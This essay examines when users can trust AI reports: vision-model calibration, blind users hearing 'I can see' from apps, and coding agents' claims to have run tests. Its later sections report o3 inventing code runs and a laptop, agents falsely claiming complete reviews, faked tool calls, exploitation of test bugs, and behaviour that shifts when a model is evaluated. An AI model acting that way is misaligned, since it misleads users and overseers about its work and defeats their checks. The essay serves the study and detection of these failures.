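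A model that answers from a stereotype can mislead a user who shares it. Suppose a user is 90% confident that the bird is a parrot, and the model answers "parrot" from the stereotype alone. If the user treats the answer as independent evidence from the picture, with a likelihood ratio of 10, the user's confidence rises to about 99%. But the user has only counted the same stereotype twice, because the model learned it from text by millions of people who share it.

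Philosophers disagree about why Jill's experience loses its force. In a later essay, *Weakening the power of experience*, Siegel considers several explanations. One is that Jill has a defeater, because she could notice that what she sees matches what she feared. Siegel replies that any experience would then lose force whenever it matched what the person wanted, feared or suspected. The same reply applies to chatbots, since a user can't reject every unsurprising answer.

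Reliabilists can say that fear is an unreliable guide to other people's faces. Siegel objects that strengthening a belief circularly can be just as likely to lead to the truth as forming it was in the first place. For example, a model that answers "parrot" for every pirate is very reliable if almost all of them have parrots. Siegel's explanation, inferentialism, is that an experience can itself result from something like an inference, and can be badly founded if the inference started from an unjustified belief.

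The comparison with Jill isn't exact. Siegel stipulates that Jill's belief changes how Jack's face looks to her, and sets aside cases in which it changes only what she concludes from a face that looks neutral. Models may be closer to the cases Siegel sets aside. Vankadaru and DuTell cite several studies in which researchers could still recover the image's evidence from a model's internal activity even though the prior had determined its answer. This makes little difference to the user, who receives only the conclusion.

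### Calibration

It would help if models said how sure they were. A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that the model is right about 90% of the time when it says "90% sure". Suppose a model reads 100 labels. It says "90% sure" about 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It says "60% sure" about the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%. The gaps are 10 and 5 points. Weighting them by the number of labels gives the expected calibration error:

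0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

A perfectly calibrated model isn't necessarily helpful. If a model gets 70% of all labels right and says "70% sure" every time, its calibration error is 0, but the user can't tell from its stated confidence which labels to check.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for ten vision-language models. On MMMU-Pro, the test of college subjects, it was 0.047 for o3 and 0.321 for GPT-4.1. Most of the models were overconfident. Nine of the ten were worse calibrated when they got the same problems as pictures instead of text.

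The exception was o3, which was well calibrated on most of the tests. Yet in OpenAI's test, o3 usually gave confident answers about charts that were missing. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions can evidently still be overconfident when something is wrong with the input.

### "95% sure" as a witness's statement

Some philosophers and engineers would say that calibration is the wrong standard. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that "I'm 95% sure" is the testimony of a witness who claims to have perceived something, not a measurement. We judge such witnesses by whether they can give reasons, whether their confidence fits those reasons, and whether they become less confident when they learn of a defeater (a reason to doubt their claim). A good witness becomes less sure if someone covers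 half the label, but not if someone merely repeats "Are you really sure?"

The paper illustrates this with a small probe of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model classified 30 images while the researchers added noise, covered parts of the image, challenged its answers in text or pressured it without giving a reason. It gave specific visual reasons for its answers, but when the images were mildly damaged, its stated confidence stayed close to the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker.

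Average calibration can hide this failure. The earlier model read about 95% of a set of labels correctly but only 60% of those in small print. If it reports 95% confidence every time, it is almost perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence is far too high on small print. A tester who thinks of the model as a witness would make the print smaller and check whether the confidence falls.

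But a tester who cares about calibration can find the same fault by calculating the error separately for small print. It also seems that a statement can be both testimony and something to score. Weather forecasters give reasons and revise their forecasts when new data arrive, and we still check whether it rains on 70% of the days for which they said 70%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a practical reason to keep checking, which is that users rarely see a model's internal probabilities and so rely on what it says and how it behaves.

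Stated confidence can be informative even when it is badly calibrated, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the language models' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27. The researchers replaced each stated number with the share of earlier answers at that confidence that had been correct, which cut the error to between 0.005 and 0.032. The converted numbers also helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for its internal probabilities. This is better evidence than the lower error, since converting every number to the model's average accuracy would also give a low error.

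Larger studies of images mostly support the worry behind the 30-image probe. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the written analysis that came before a model's confidence score. Qwen3-VL-8B's visual confidence scores barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases, and this share rose to 70% to 79% after training meant to improve calibration. The training made the scores slightly less sensitive to the stated reasons, as one might fear if developers aimed only for a low calibration error.

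Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, asked twelve models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but the models' uncertainty hardly rose. Fazla and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the models' probabilities and from the variation among repeated answers, so models' poor wording of their uncertainty can't fully explain the result. Uncertainty still helped predict errors, because the answers that were more uncertain before the change were more likely to be wrong after it.

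So the testimonial view supplies a good test, which is to weaken the evidence and see whether the system's confidence falls. It doesn't show that calibration is a mistake, because a user also needs to know how often "95% sure" turns out to be right.

### Getting a model to say "I don't know"

A model can have information about its own uncertainty and still not express it. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found this in two small models given damaged photographs. Their internal probabilities tracked their errors, but their stated confidence did not.

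Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found something similar in *TRAPSBench*, using 1,404 pairs of simulated videos. One video in each pair shows how an event turns out, and the other doesn't, for example because a wall hides the outcome or the video stops before tumbling dice have settled. The right answer for the second video is "I don't know". Without special instructions, GPT-5 Pro declined to answer 18% of the unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 30%. A simple classifier could often detect from a smaller open model's internal activity whether the outcome was visible, even though the model usually answered either way.

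The models declined far more of the unanswerable questions when Pramono and colleagues told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. With this instruction, GPT-5 Pro declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83%. They declined fewer than 5% of the answerable questions.

Telling a model that it may answer "unknown" doesn't always help. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, found that this permission made models much more reliable on noisy everyday photographs but not on images of galaxies, because the models lacked the knowledge to recognise ambiguous cases. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), most models rarely chose an "unknown" option even when the picture showed almost nothing. Models may also need to be told when to choose it. Adding such an instruction is easy, but the answer that follows can still be a guess.

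### How often current models are right

The best models of late 2026 make few mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. More than half include an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people working without tools scored 91% on the original questions, from which the researchers made variants.

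The questions come in groups of four close variants. When a model had to answer all four correctly four times each, the average for the top five models fell to 86%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time, so the errors must be concentrated on particular questions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made nearly all its errors on questions it got wrong every time. It got 97.8% right on one try, and allowing four tries raised the chance of at least one correct answer to only 97.9%. Asking it the same question again is therefore a poor way to catch its mistakes.

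Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on mathematical questions was 42 points higher with high reasoning effort than with low, but its score on visual questions was only 3 points higher. In another 8% of the wrong answers, as with the parrot, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that the researchers had changed.

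The 96% to 98% depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions, so it is not an accuracy rate for everyday use. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) included only visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, and left out those that models found too easy. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.8% on Humanity's First Exam, answered only 65.6% of these questions correctly in at least one of three tries. It scored 27.5% on counting, the best result of the eight models. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, but they used older models to select them.

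Kelly and colleagues also recorded whether the models expressed any doubt when they answered wrongly. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. These figures don't show that Anthropic's models give better warnings, because the researchers did not count hedges in correct answers. If Anthropic's models hedge on 39% of those too, users can't judge from a hedge whether the answer is right.

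## Blind users and the words "I can see"

Many blind people use a model's answers about pictures in daily life, but they can't check a doubtful answer by looking at the picture, as sighted users can. The app Be My Eyes connects blind users by live video with sighted volunteers, and also offers Be My AI, which describes photographs using a vision-language model. At a road crossing, a user might hear "I can see that the light is green" from either a volunteer or the model. A volunteer who says this is looking at the light, but it is less clear what the user may conclude when the words come from a model.

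### What blind users ask and how often the answers are wrong

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind or low-vision people an app modelled on commercial ones and collected 551 diary entries. Each person used the app, which ran on GPT-4o, for about two weeks in late 2024. Participants took a photograph, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions. They asked what kind of apple they had, whether some pomegranates looked ripe and how much sugar a serving contained. A Paralympic athlete checked that her guide dog was still nearby while she ran on a treadmill, and one man tried the app on a crossing light.

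The researchers compared the app's output with the photographs. They found no errors in 92% of the one-sentence descriptions, but the app gave wholly or partly wrong answers to 22% of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photographs, and left another 15% unanswered.

People asked about text more than anything else, and those answers had the highest error rate. Of 156 such questions, the app got 64 wholly or partly right and 54 wholly or partly wrong, so 46% of the answers it gave contained something false. Some errors were small but serious, such as confusing 100 mg with 200 mg on a medicine. The app declined to answer 28 questions, mostly because the model treated the content as sensitive. When the text was unreadable, the app tended to answer confidently anyway.

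GPT-4o is an old model, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But pill bottles have long been hard for such tools. In an earlier study that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite, two reading aids recognised every word in print such as magazines, but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

Participants trusted most of what the app told them. Their average rating was 3.76 out of 5, and they chose one of the two lowest ratings for only 26 of 446 entries. Low ratings typically came from people who discovered an error straight away, by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. One man asked whether there was any blue mould on his cheese. The app answered that there was none, but a friend with him could see some. If he had been alone, he would have had no particular reason to give that answer a low rating.

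### Checking an answer without sight

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) report in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* that blind users check descriptions by taking another photograph from a different angle, trying a second app, using their other senses or asking a sighted person. These users also notice things that don't belong, such as an accordion in a kitchen. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), Be My AI described an object behind a woman, who checked and found nothing there.

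Checking for things that don't belong works badly when a model answers from what is typical, as it did when it turned the pirate's eagle into a parrot. If a model invents a kettle in a kitchen, the description still sounds right. The user can discover by touch that there is no kettle, but can't check the date printed on a bottle or the colour of a traffic light that way.

Some people therefore limit what they use the apps for. A participant in *SceneScout* (2025), a study of AI descriptions of street images, said, "I don't trust nothing until I touch that pedestrian signal." In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), people trusted AI less when a mistake would be more serious, as with medicine. But when something minor went wrong, they often blamed their own camera work or the lighting, because they couldn't tell whether the problem was the photo or the AI's reading of it.

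This makes a user's own experience a poor guide to how reliable the app is. Suppose the app gets 22 answers in 100 wrong and the user notices half of these errors. Blind people noticed about half in a study of object-recognition tools that Chen and colleagues cite. If the user blames the photograph for half of the errors they notice, they will count only five or six against the app, and it will seem to be right about 95% of the time instead of 78%.

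On a reductionist view, a record like this one gives blind users much stronger reasons for trust than it should. A non-reductionist would worry that only other people can see most of the defeaters. On either view, blind users need sighted testers to check the app and publish the results.

A general warning can't replace such results. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, who provided the app in the diary study, told participants not to base critical decisions solely on its output. Participants still used it to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens. Some may have heeded the warning by checking the answers in other ways. But the warning didn't help them tell which answers were wrong, and for some questions the only alternative was to find a sighted person.

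Comparing several descriptions helps more. Chen and colleagues had 15 blind people judge AI descriptions of nine difficult images. Participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image as unreliable when given one description, and 2.62 when given a version that combined nine descriptions from three models and pointed out where they disagreed. Their average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7. Part of the increase in flagged claims was probably because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. But the share of flags that were false alarms fell, from 5 of 24 with one description to 13 of 118 with the combined version, so participants weren't just becoming suspicious of everything.

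When participants had the combined version, the descriptions disagreed on 94% of the claims they flagged. They would therefore probably miss an error that all the models made. If all nine descriptions called the eagle a parrot, the agreement would make users more confident. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes another approach, in which blind people explored an image by touch, in layers, instead of reading a caption. This made them more sceptical of AI errors.

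### What "I can see that the light is green" claims

A hearer may infer three things from this sentence: that the speaker is having a visual experience, that the statement rests on present visual input, and that the light is green. When a volunteer says it while looking at the light on a video call, all three are normally true.

A volunteer can see that the light is green only if it is green. If the light is red, the volunteer only thinks it is green. "The light looks green" could still be true, for instance if the sun is shining on the lens.

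The word "see" doesn't always imply a visual experience. Someone can say "I see that the meeting has moved to Tuesday" after a screen reader has read out an email, and nobody thinks they are reporting a visual experience. "I can see" is harder to interpret this way when it refers to a traffic light, so some users may well take it to mean that the model has an experience of green.

A user can have good reason to believe that the model's statement is based on visual input without knowing whether the model experiences anything. Suppose testers gave the model photographs of hundreds of crossings, and it correctly said whether each light was green or red. If the app also confirms that today's photograph arrived, the user has good evidence that the model's answer came from the photograph. A talking colour detector could pass the same test, and few people would suppose that it has experiences. Research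 cited in *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even people can take in visual information without being conscious of it.

Asking the model whether it really sees would not help. Šekrst (2026) argues in *Who Put the I in AI?* that a machine's statement about its own state is evidence for that state only if the statement is about that machine and the state helped cause it. In the training data of small open models, Šekrst found that the standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the huge body of text used in the first stage, but common in the small set of example dialogues that developers chose for a later stage. A model trained to deny having experiences would deny them whether or not it had any, so its denial is no better as evidence than another model's trained claim to be conscious.

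Šekrst studied models far smaller than those behind current apps, but the two conditions apply to any model. They are also much easier to test for visual input than for experience. A tester can remove the photograph and check whether the model still writes "I can see". If it does, receiving a photograph isn't what causes those words.

In a mirage, the claim about input is false even if the claim about the light is true. Suppose the upload fails, the model writes "I can see that the light is green" anyway, and the light happens to be green. The sentence is still false, because the model did not see or detect the light. The user is right about the light but wrong about where the report came from, and after crossing safely will probably remember it as a correct reading. If lights are green half the time and the model reports "green" whenever an upload fails, half of its mirages will seem to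 be confirmed in this way.

The word "present" also matters, because traffic lights change. Suppose a light stays green for 20 seconds, the user photographs it at a random moment while it is green, and the reply takes five seconds to arrive. One time in four, the light will no longer be green when the user gets the answer. The model will have read the photograph correctly, but a volunteer watching live video would have noticed the change. The photograph may also show the light for cars rather than the one for pedestrians.

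The word "see" can prompt a model to produce visual detail when it has no image. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave text-only models captions and asked them to "see" what the captions described. Given a caption that named only the dish nasi goreng Pattaya, the model described fried rice, an omelette and possible toppings. The cue brought the model's internal patterns closer to those of a model trained on images. When the text-only model answered questions about pictures using only their captions, the cue also raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%. The details were often appropriate because text contains a lot of information about what things look like.

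### Experiments on wording and trust

The best-known experiment on this with blind people predates chatbots. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first watched six blind people go through tweets with automatic captions, after warning them that some captions would be wrong. One tweet from Hillary Clinton denied that the country's best days were over. Its caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but the photograph showed Clinton walking on stage. One woman reconciled the caption with the tweet by supposing that the skateboarder was an old man. She had said she only half trusted the captions and always checked a picture with her daughter before sharing it, but she admitted she would probably have shared this one.

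MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings on 100 blind or visually impaired people. Some received captions that stressed the chance of being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", while others received captions that stressed the chance of being wrong, such as "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". The wording didn't significantly affect how much people trusted the captions overall. But when a caption didn't fit its tweet, people trusted it less if it stressed the chance of error (1.8 versus 2.0 on a three-point scale). When a caption did fit, they found this wording slightly more helpful. Using numbers rather than words such as "really confident" made no significant difference.

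The effect is small but in the right direction, since all the captions that didn't fit were at least partly wrong. The experiment can't show which words caused it, because most of the captions that stressed the chance of error also added "I think", and so differed from the others in two ways.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, compared personal and impersonal hedges. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most also received answers from a fictional AI search engine. Half of the engine's answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either a personal one such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

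| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with personal hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the personal hedges made a statistically significant difference compared with unhedged answers. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the results don't show that "I" is what makes a hedge work. Within the groups, the impersonal hedges had the larger effect on agreement. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% in the personal group.

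The hedges were also unrelated to whether an answer was right. They helped partly because the engine was wrong so often that relying on it less was a good idea. In the group with personal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the engine was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the engine was right. If these estimates held for other systems, such hedges would help overall only when a system was right less than about 74% of the time. With a system right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by about 2.4 points. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers that draws on this experiment, recommends personal hedges but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and should be tested with real users.

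Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two health apps. In each pair, one description used human-like language and the other avoided it. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the human-like description. But in the first of the two studies, people chose four products 54% to 64% of the time when the description implied that the product had mental abilities, as words like "know" and "decide" do. Inie and colleagues count "see" as both this kind of word and a biological metaphor. However, their participants read advertisements for products, not statements by the products, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to an app that says "I can see".

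The newer studies also don't test whether a perceptual verb such as "see" changes what people believe. Chen and colleagues varied how many descriptions people received and how the app combined them, and the diary study used whatever wording GPT-4o produced.

### An experiment on "see"

To find out, researchers would have to vary the perceptual verb separately from the word "I", for example with four versions of the same report:

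| | With "I" or "my" | Without "I" or "my" |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual verb | "I can see that the light is green." | "One can see that the light is green." |
| No perceptual verb | "My answer is that the light is green." | "The answer is that the light is green." |

Blind participants would stand at a mock crossing with recorded traffic noise and receive many such reports, some true and some false. Some reports would be based on a current photograph, some on an old one and some on no photograph. After each report, they would decide whether to cross, wait or ask for a second opinion. They would also say whether they thought the app had received a picture, how recent it was, and whether the app experienced anything.

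People's actions matter more here than how much trust they report. The woman with the skateboard caption described herself as cautious but would have shared it anyway. A good wording would make people cross less often when a report is false, while hardly affecting what they do when it is true. A wording that lowers trust in all reports equally is not much use.

The experiment would need about 720 decisions for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment (80.9% versus 74.8%), even if all the decisions were independent. Twenty people each making 36 decisions per wording would supply that many, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the experiment would need more than twenty people.

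### Whether models should stop using such words

People who want models to drop "I can see" argue that it encourages unwarranted trust. Blind people are used to hearing these words from people who really were looking, and on Be My Eyes they may hear them from a volunteer one day and a model the next. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that blind users were more inclined than sighted evaluators to consider fluent but wrong answers plausible. Kim and colleagues suspect that the first person strengthens any message, so it might make an unjustified claim more persuasive just as it can make a warning more effective. If a model writes "I observed" in a report for a police officer to sign, the phrase may mislead a court as well.

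"I can see" is the ordinary way to show where a statement comes from. Suppose an app tells a blind user that a medicine should be taken with food. The user needs to know whether this is printed on the label or is just common advice. The app can make this clear by saying "I can see on the label that you should take it with food" instead of just "Take it with food." A model that dropped all such phrases would sound less human, but its users would know less about its sources.

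Replacing "I can see" with "the image shows" doesn't solve the problem. It avoids suggesting an experience, but it still implies that the model received an image, so it is just as false in a mirage. The X-ray report that GPT-5 wrote without an X-ray used the impersonal style usual in radiology, which made it no more trustworthy. "The image shows" may even sound more objective, because it presents the model's interpretation as something anyone could find in the picture, and a blind user can't easily check whether it's there.

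The table compares what different wordings about the same light commit a system to.

| Wording | About the light | About the source |
|---|---|---|
| "I can see that the light is green." | It is green now | Present visual input, and perhaps an experience |
| "The image shows a green light." | It was green in the image | An image, of unstated age |
| "The light looks green." | It may be green | Probably visual input |
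| "The light is green." | It is green now | Nothing |
| "I'm not sure, but the light seems to be green." | It is probably green | Nothing definite |
| "All nine descriptions of your photo mention a green light." | Nothing directly | Nine model outputs that agree |
| "In your photo from eight seconds ago, the left-hand signal appears green. I can't tell if it is for pedestrians." | One signal was probably green eight seconds ago | A particular photo, with its age |

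The last wording is the most useful at a crossing, although it is the longest and least reassuring. From it, the user learns that the light may have changed and that the photograph may show the wrong light. The user can then listen to the traffic, feel for a tactile signal or take another photograph. For the colour of a shirt, "It looks green" would be enough, and few people would want to hear the age of the photograph every time. Several participants in the diary study already found that getting information out of the app took too much prompting.

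A model can't be relied on to produce the last wording truthfully by itself, because it doesn't receive the photo's metadata and would have to make up the "eight seconds". The app has the time the photo was taken and can check whether the upload succeeded, so it could add the words "In your photo from eight seconds ago" itself, and only when a photo has reached the model. Those words would then depend on the photo's arrival, as Šekrst's condition about causes requires. The reported colour would still need a separate test.

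## Coding agents that say they ran the tests

A coding agent writes and edits programs through tools, and usually ends by reporting to the person who set the task. "I ran the tests and they passed" is an observation report about the agent's own actions and their results. (Tests are small programs that run other code and check that it behaves as intended.) The reader has rarely watched the work but, unlike a blind user at a crossing, can often check what happened in the log kept by the software that runs the agent's commands.

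### The laptop that o3 didn't have

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code in tests where it had no tool for doing so. The researchers talked to o3 themselves, had another model generate many more conversations, and searched the transcripts with Docent, their own analysis software. They found the same behaviour in the older models o1 and o3-mini.

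In one conversation, o3 gave a user a number and claimed to have checked with a program that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, which SegmentFault summarises, o3 said it had timed some code outside ChatGPT, on a 2021 MacBook Pro with 32 GB of memory, and copied the numbers across. As with the X-ray reports written without X-rays, the detail was no evidence that o3 had done what it described.

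Transluce suggested several causes but established none. Training that rewards correct final answers gives a model no credit for admitting that it couldn't do a step. A model trained with a code tool may also act as if it still has one when it doesn't. o3 lost its private reasoning after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer, it couldn't consult that reasoning and produced a plausible story instead. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI later blamed graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI's remedy was the same training on impossible tasks that taught GPT-5 to report missing images.

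### Four ways the report can be wrong

Current agents usually have a tool for running code, so their reports can go wrong in more ways than those of a model without one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real sessions in which a programmer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the mistake. The cases illustrate four kinds of failure.

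One agent said it had added an explanatory tooltip in seven places in a program. In one of them, a chart button, it had only imported the tooltip code and never used it to display a tooltip.

**The agent acted but didn't read the output.** Another agent ran a code checker, filtered its output down to a line that began "Checked 236 files", and reported "All clean." The checker prints that line even when it finds problems, and a later run found one. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's findings from 886 internal sessions, describes a related habit of skipping checks that take almost no effort.

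**The agent misreported the output.** An agent added four files to the existing six and reported that there were now 14, although the directory listing showed ten. A model's expectations can also cause this failure. When Smyth and colleagues asked a model to check a proof with a planted mistake, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved it.

**The agent summarised the output too favourably.** One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done." The tests had passed, but the upload mistake left the programmer's request unfinished.

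Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims, of which 69% overstated success and 13% misreported observations. The real difference is probably smaller, because a programmer soon notices that a feature still doesn't work but has little reason to recount the files in a directory.

### How often current agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues also took a random sample of 435 reports, whether or not anyone had complained, and checked each against the log of the work that preceded it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. Their other figures imply that about a fifth of the individual claims they could assess were false or unsupported. Some of these mistakes would do little harm. The sample covers only public projects whose programmers had agreed to share their logs.

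Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models on five long reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of 100 files, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The study counted a file as opened if the agent received even one line unique to that file. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't disclose the gap. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 100 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34. Grok-4.6 did so in only 8, but didn't disclose the gap in 54.

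Agents that made these false claims missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But the researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these aren't error rates for everyday work.

Developers report much lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a classifier flagged 0.18% of the model's training episodes as having a final report that contradicted what the model had done, compared with 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 in the same environments. In another Anthropic test, models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and flagged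 serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that count includes other kinds of misconduct as well as false reports.

Much of the gap between 0.18% and 37% probably comes from what each study counts. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, while Yang and colleagues counted any report with a claim that went beyond the evidence. The tasks also differ, since training episodes aren't real projects. The direction of Anthropic's figures is encouraging, but a programmer deciding whether to check a report should give more weight to the 37%. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says Anthropic found signs that this recognition had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2.

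Overstatement also occurs in research. In a simulation based on its internal traffic, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had changed a research draft to describe an equation as computed and verified. OpenAI lists this as an example of misaligned behaviour. A colleague who trusted the draft would have had little reason to check the equation.

### Checking one claim against the log

Suppose an agent has been fixing a shop's billing code and reports, "I ran the tests and they all passed." The log contains this entry:

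- Command: `pytest tests/billing | tail -n 1`
- Exit status: 0
- Output: `46 passed, 2 skipped in 3.18s`

The entry shows that the agent ran something, so this case differs from o3's claim about its laptop. But the command ran only the tests in the billing folder. If the shop also has tests for refunds and deliveries, "the tests" includes some that the agent didn't run.

The exit status is a number that a program returns when it finishes. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means something went wrong. Here the 0 is not evidence that the tests passed, because the command would have returned 0 even if every test had failed. It passes the test results to a second program, `tail`, which prints the last line, and by default the shell returns `tail`'s exit status.

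The output is better evidence. It shows that 46 tests passed, none failed, and two didn't run, so "all passed" is wrong. An accurate report would be "46 of the 48 billing tests passed and two were skipped. I didn't run the other tests."

The reader should also check the log for later edits. If the agent edited the billing code after this command, the result applies to an older version. Yang and colleagues found an agent that uploaded a fix and then reported a website as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result was from the version before the fix.

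### Why the log favours local reductionism

The local reductionist's demand for positive reasons is easy to meet here, though it can seem excessive when a tourist asks a stranger for directions. The software that ran the commands produces the log, so a user who reads it isn't just taking the model's word again. The check above takes a minute or two. In Yang and colleagues' cases, sorting out a false claim after a user had challenged it took a median of three further messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

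A non-reductionist could accept all this and say that the error rates are a defeater, so the reader needs to check anyway. The two views differ about a reader who has never heard of the error rates. It seems careless for that person to approve a change to a payment system without opening a log that is one click away, and the reductionist can explain this more simply.

When a reader checks an agent's claim against the log, the log replaces the agent's testimony instead of supporting it. Someone who has read "46 passed" in the log no longer needs the agent to say so, and the claim becomes more like an instrument reading. But the checks also give some support to claims the reader doesn't check, especially claims of the same kind. If an agent has reported five test results correctly, there is some reason to trust its report of a sixth, but not its claim that the customer's problem is solved.

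### What the log leaves open

An agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, and people delegate work partly to avoid following it, so few read every log. The reports in Yang and colleagues' study contained about six claims each that could be settled from the log. If one of six is false, a reader who checks two at random will find it only a third of the time. It makes more sense to check the claims that a decision depends on, such as a claim that a fix is in the version customers will use.

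Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each of a coding agent's claims with the agent's log. It caught 87% of the faulty claims, while the same model caught 60% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector let through were faulty, compared with about 20% of all claims before the check. That is a large improvement, although the same team wrote the detector's categories and labelled the claims. The detector quotes its evidence, so a person can check the claims it flags without trusting it.

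The log is independent only if the agent can't alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Some agents had expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts. The software should store the log where the agent can't write to it. This also matters if a court later needs the record.

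Even a genuine log of passing tests may not show what the user cares about. One agent tested a plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it froze as soon as the user tried it. A model can also pass a test by exploiting its flaws, in which case the report that the tests passed can be true but give the user almost no information about the software. The Decoder reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs in its test environment and extracting hidden solutions.

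### Reports that carry their evidence

Yang and colleagues propose that each claim in a report should come with the record behind it, the version of the code it concerns, the conditions of the check and whatever remains unchecked. The agent with the plugin would then have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a mock client and that nobody had yet tried it with the real program, so the reader would have known what to try next.

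The software that runs the agent should copy the output into the report, because the model can misquote output that it types from memory. Even an exact quotation helps only readers who understand it. For example, a reader who sees "Checked 236 files" beside "All clean" could be misled unless they know, or suspect, that a checker can print "Checked 236 files" after finding errors.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, an early method of training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. A confession can help a reader find the right part of the log. But it is still the model's own report, so the absence of a confession is much weaker evidence than a matching log entry.

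Developers could also reward accurate reports by scoring each report separately from the work. Yang and colleagues warn against only penalising false claims, because an agent could then score well by reporting almost nothing. The agent with the tooltips should still report the places it did update and correct its claim about the one it didn't. Agents trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to evade it. The researchers haven't yet tested whether reports with attached evidence lead people to make better decisions.

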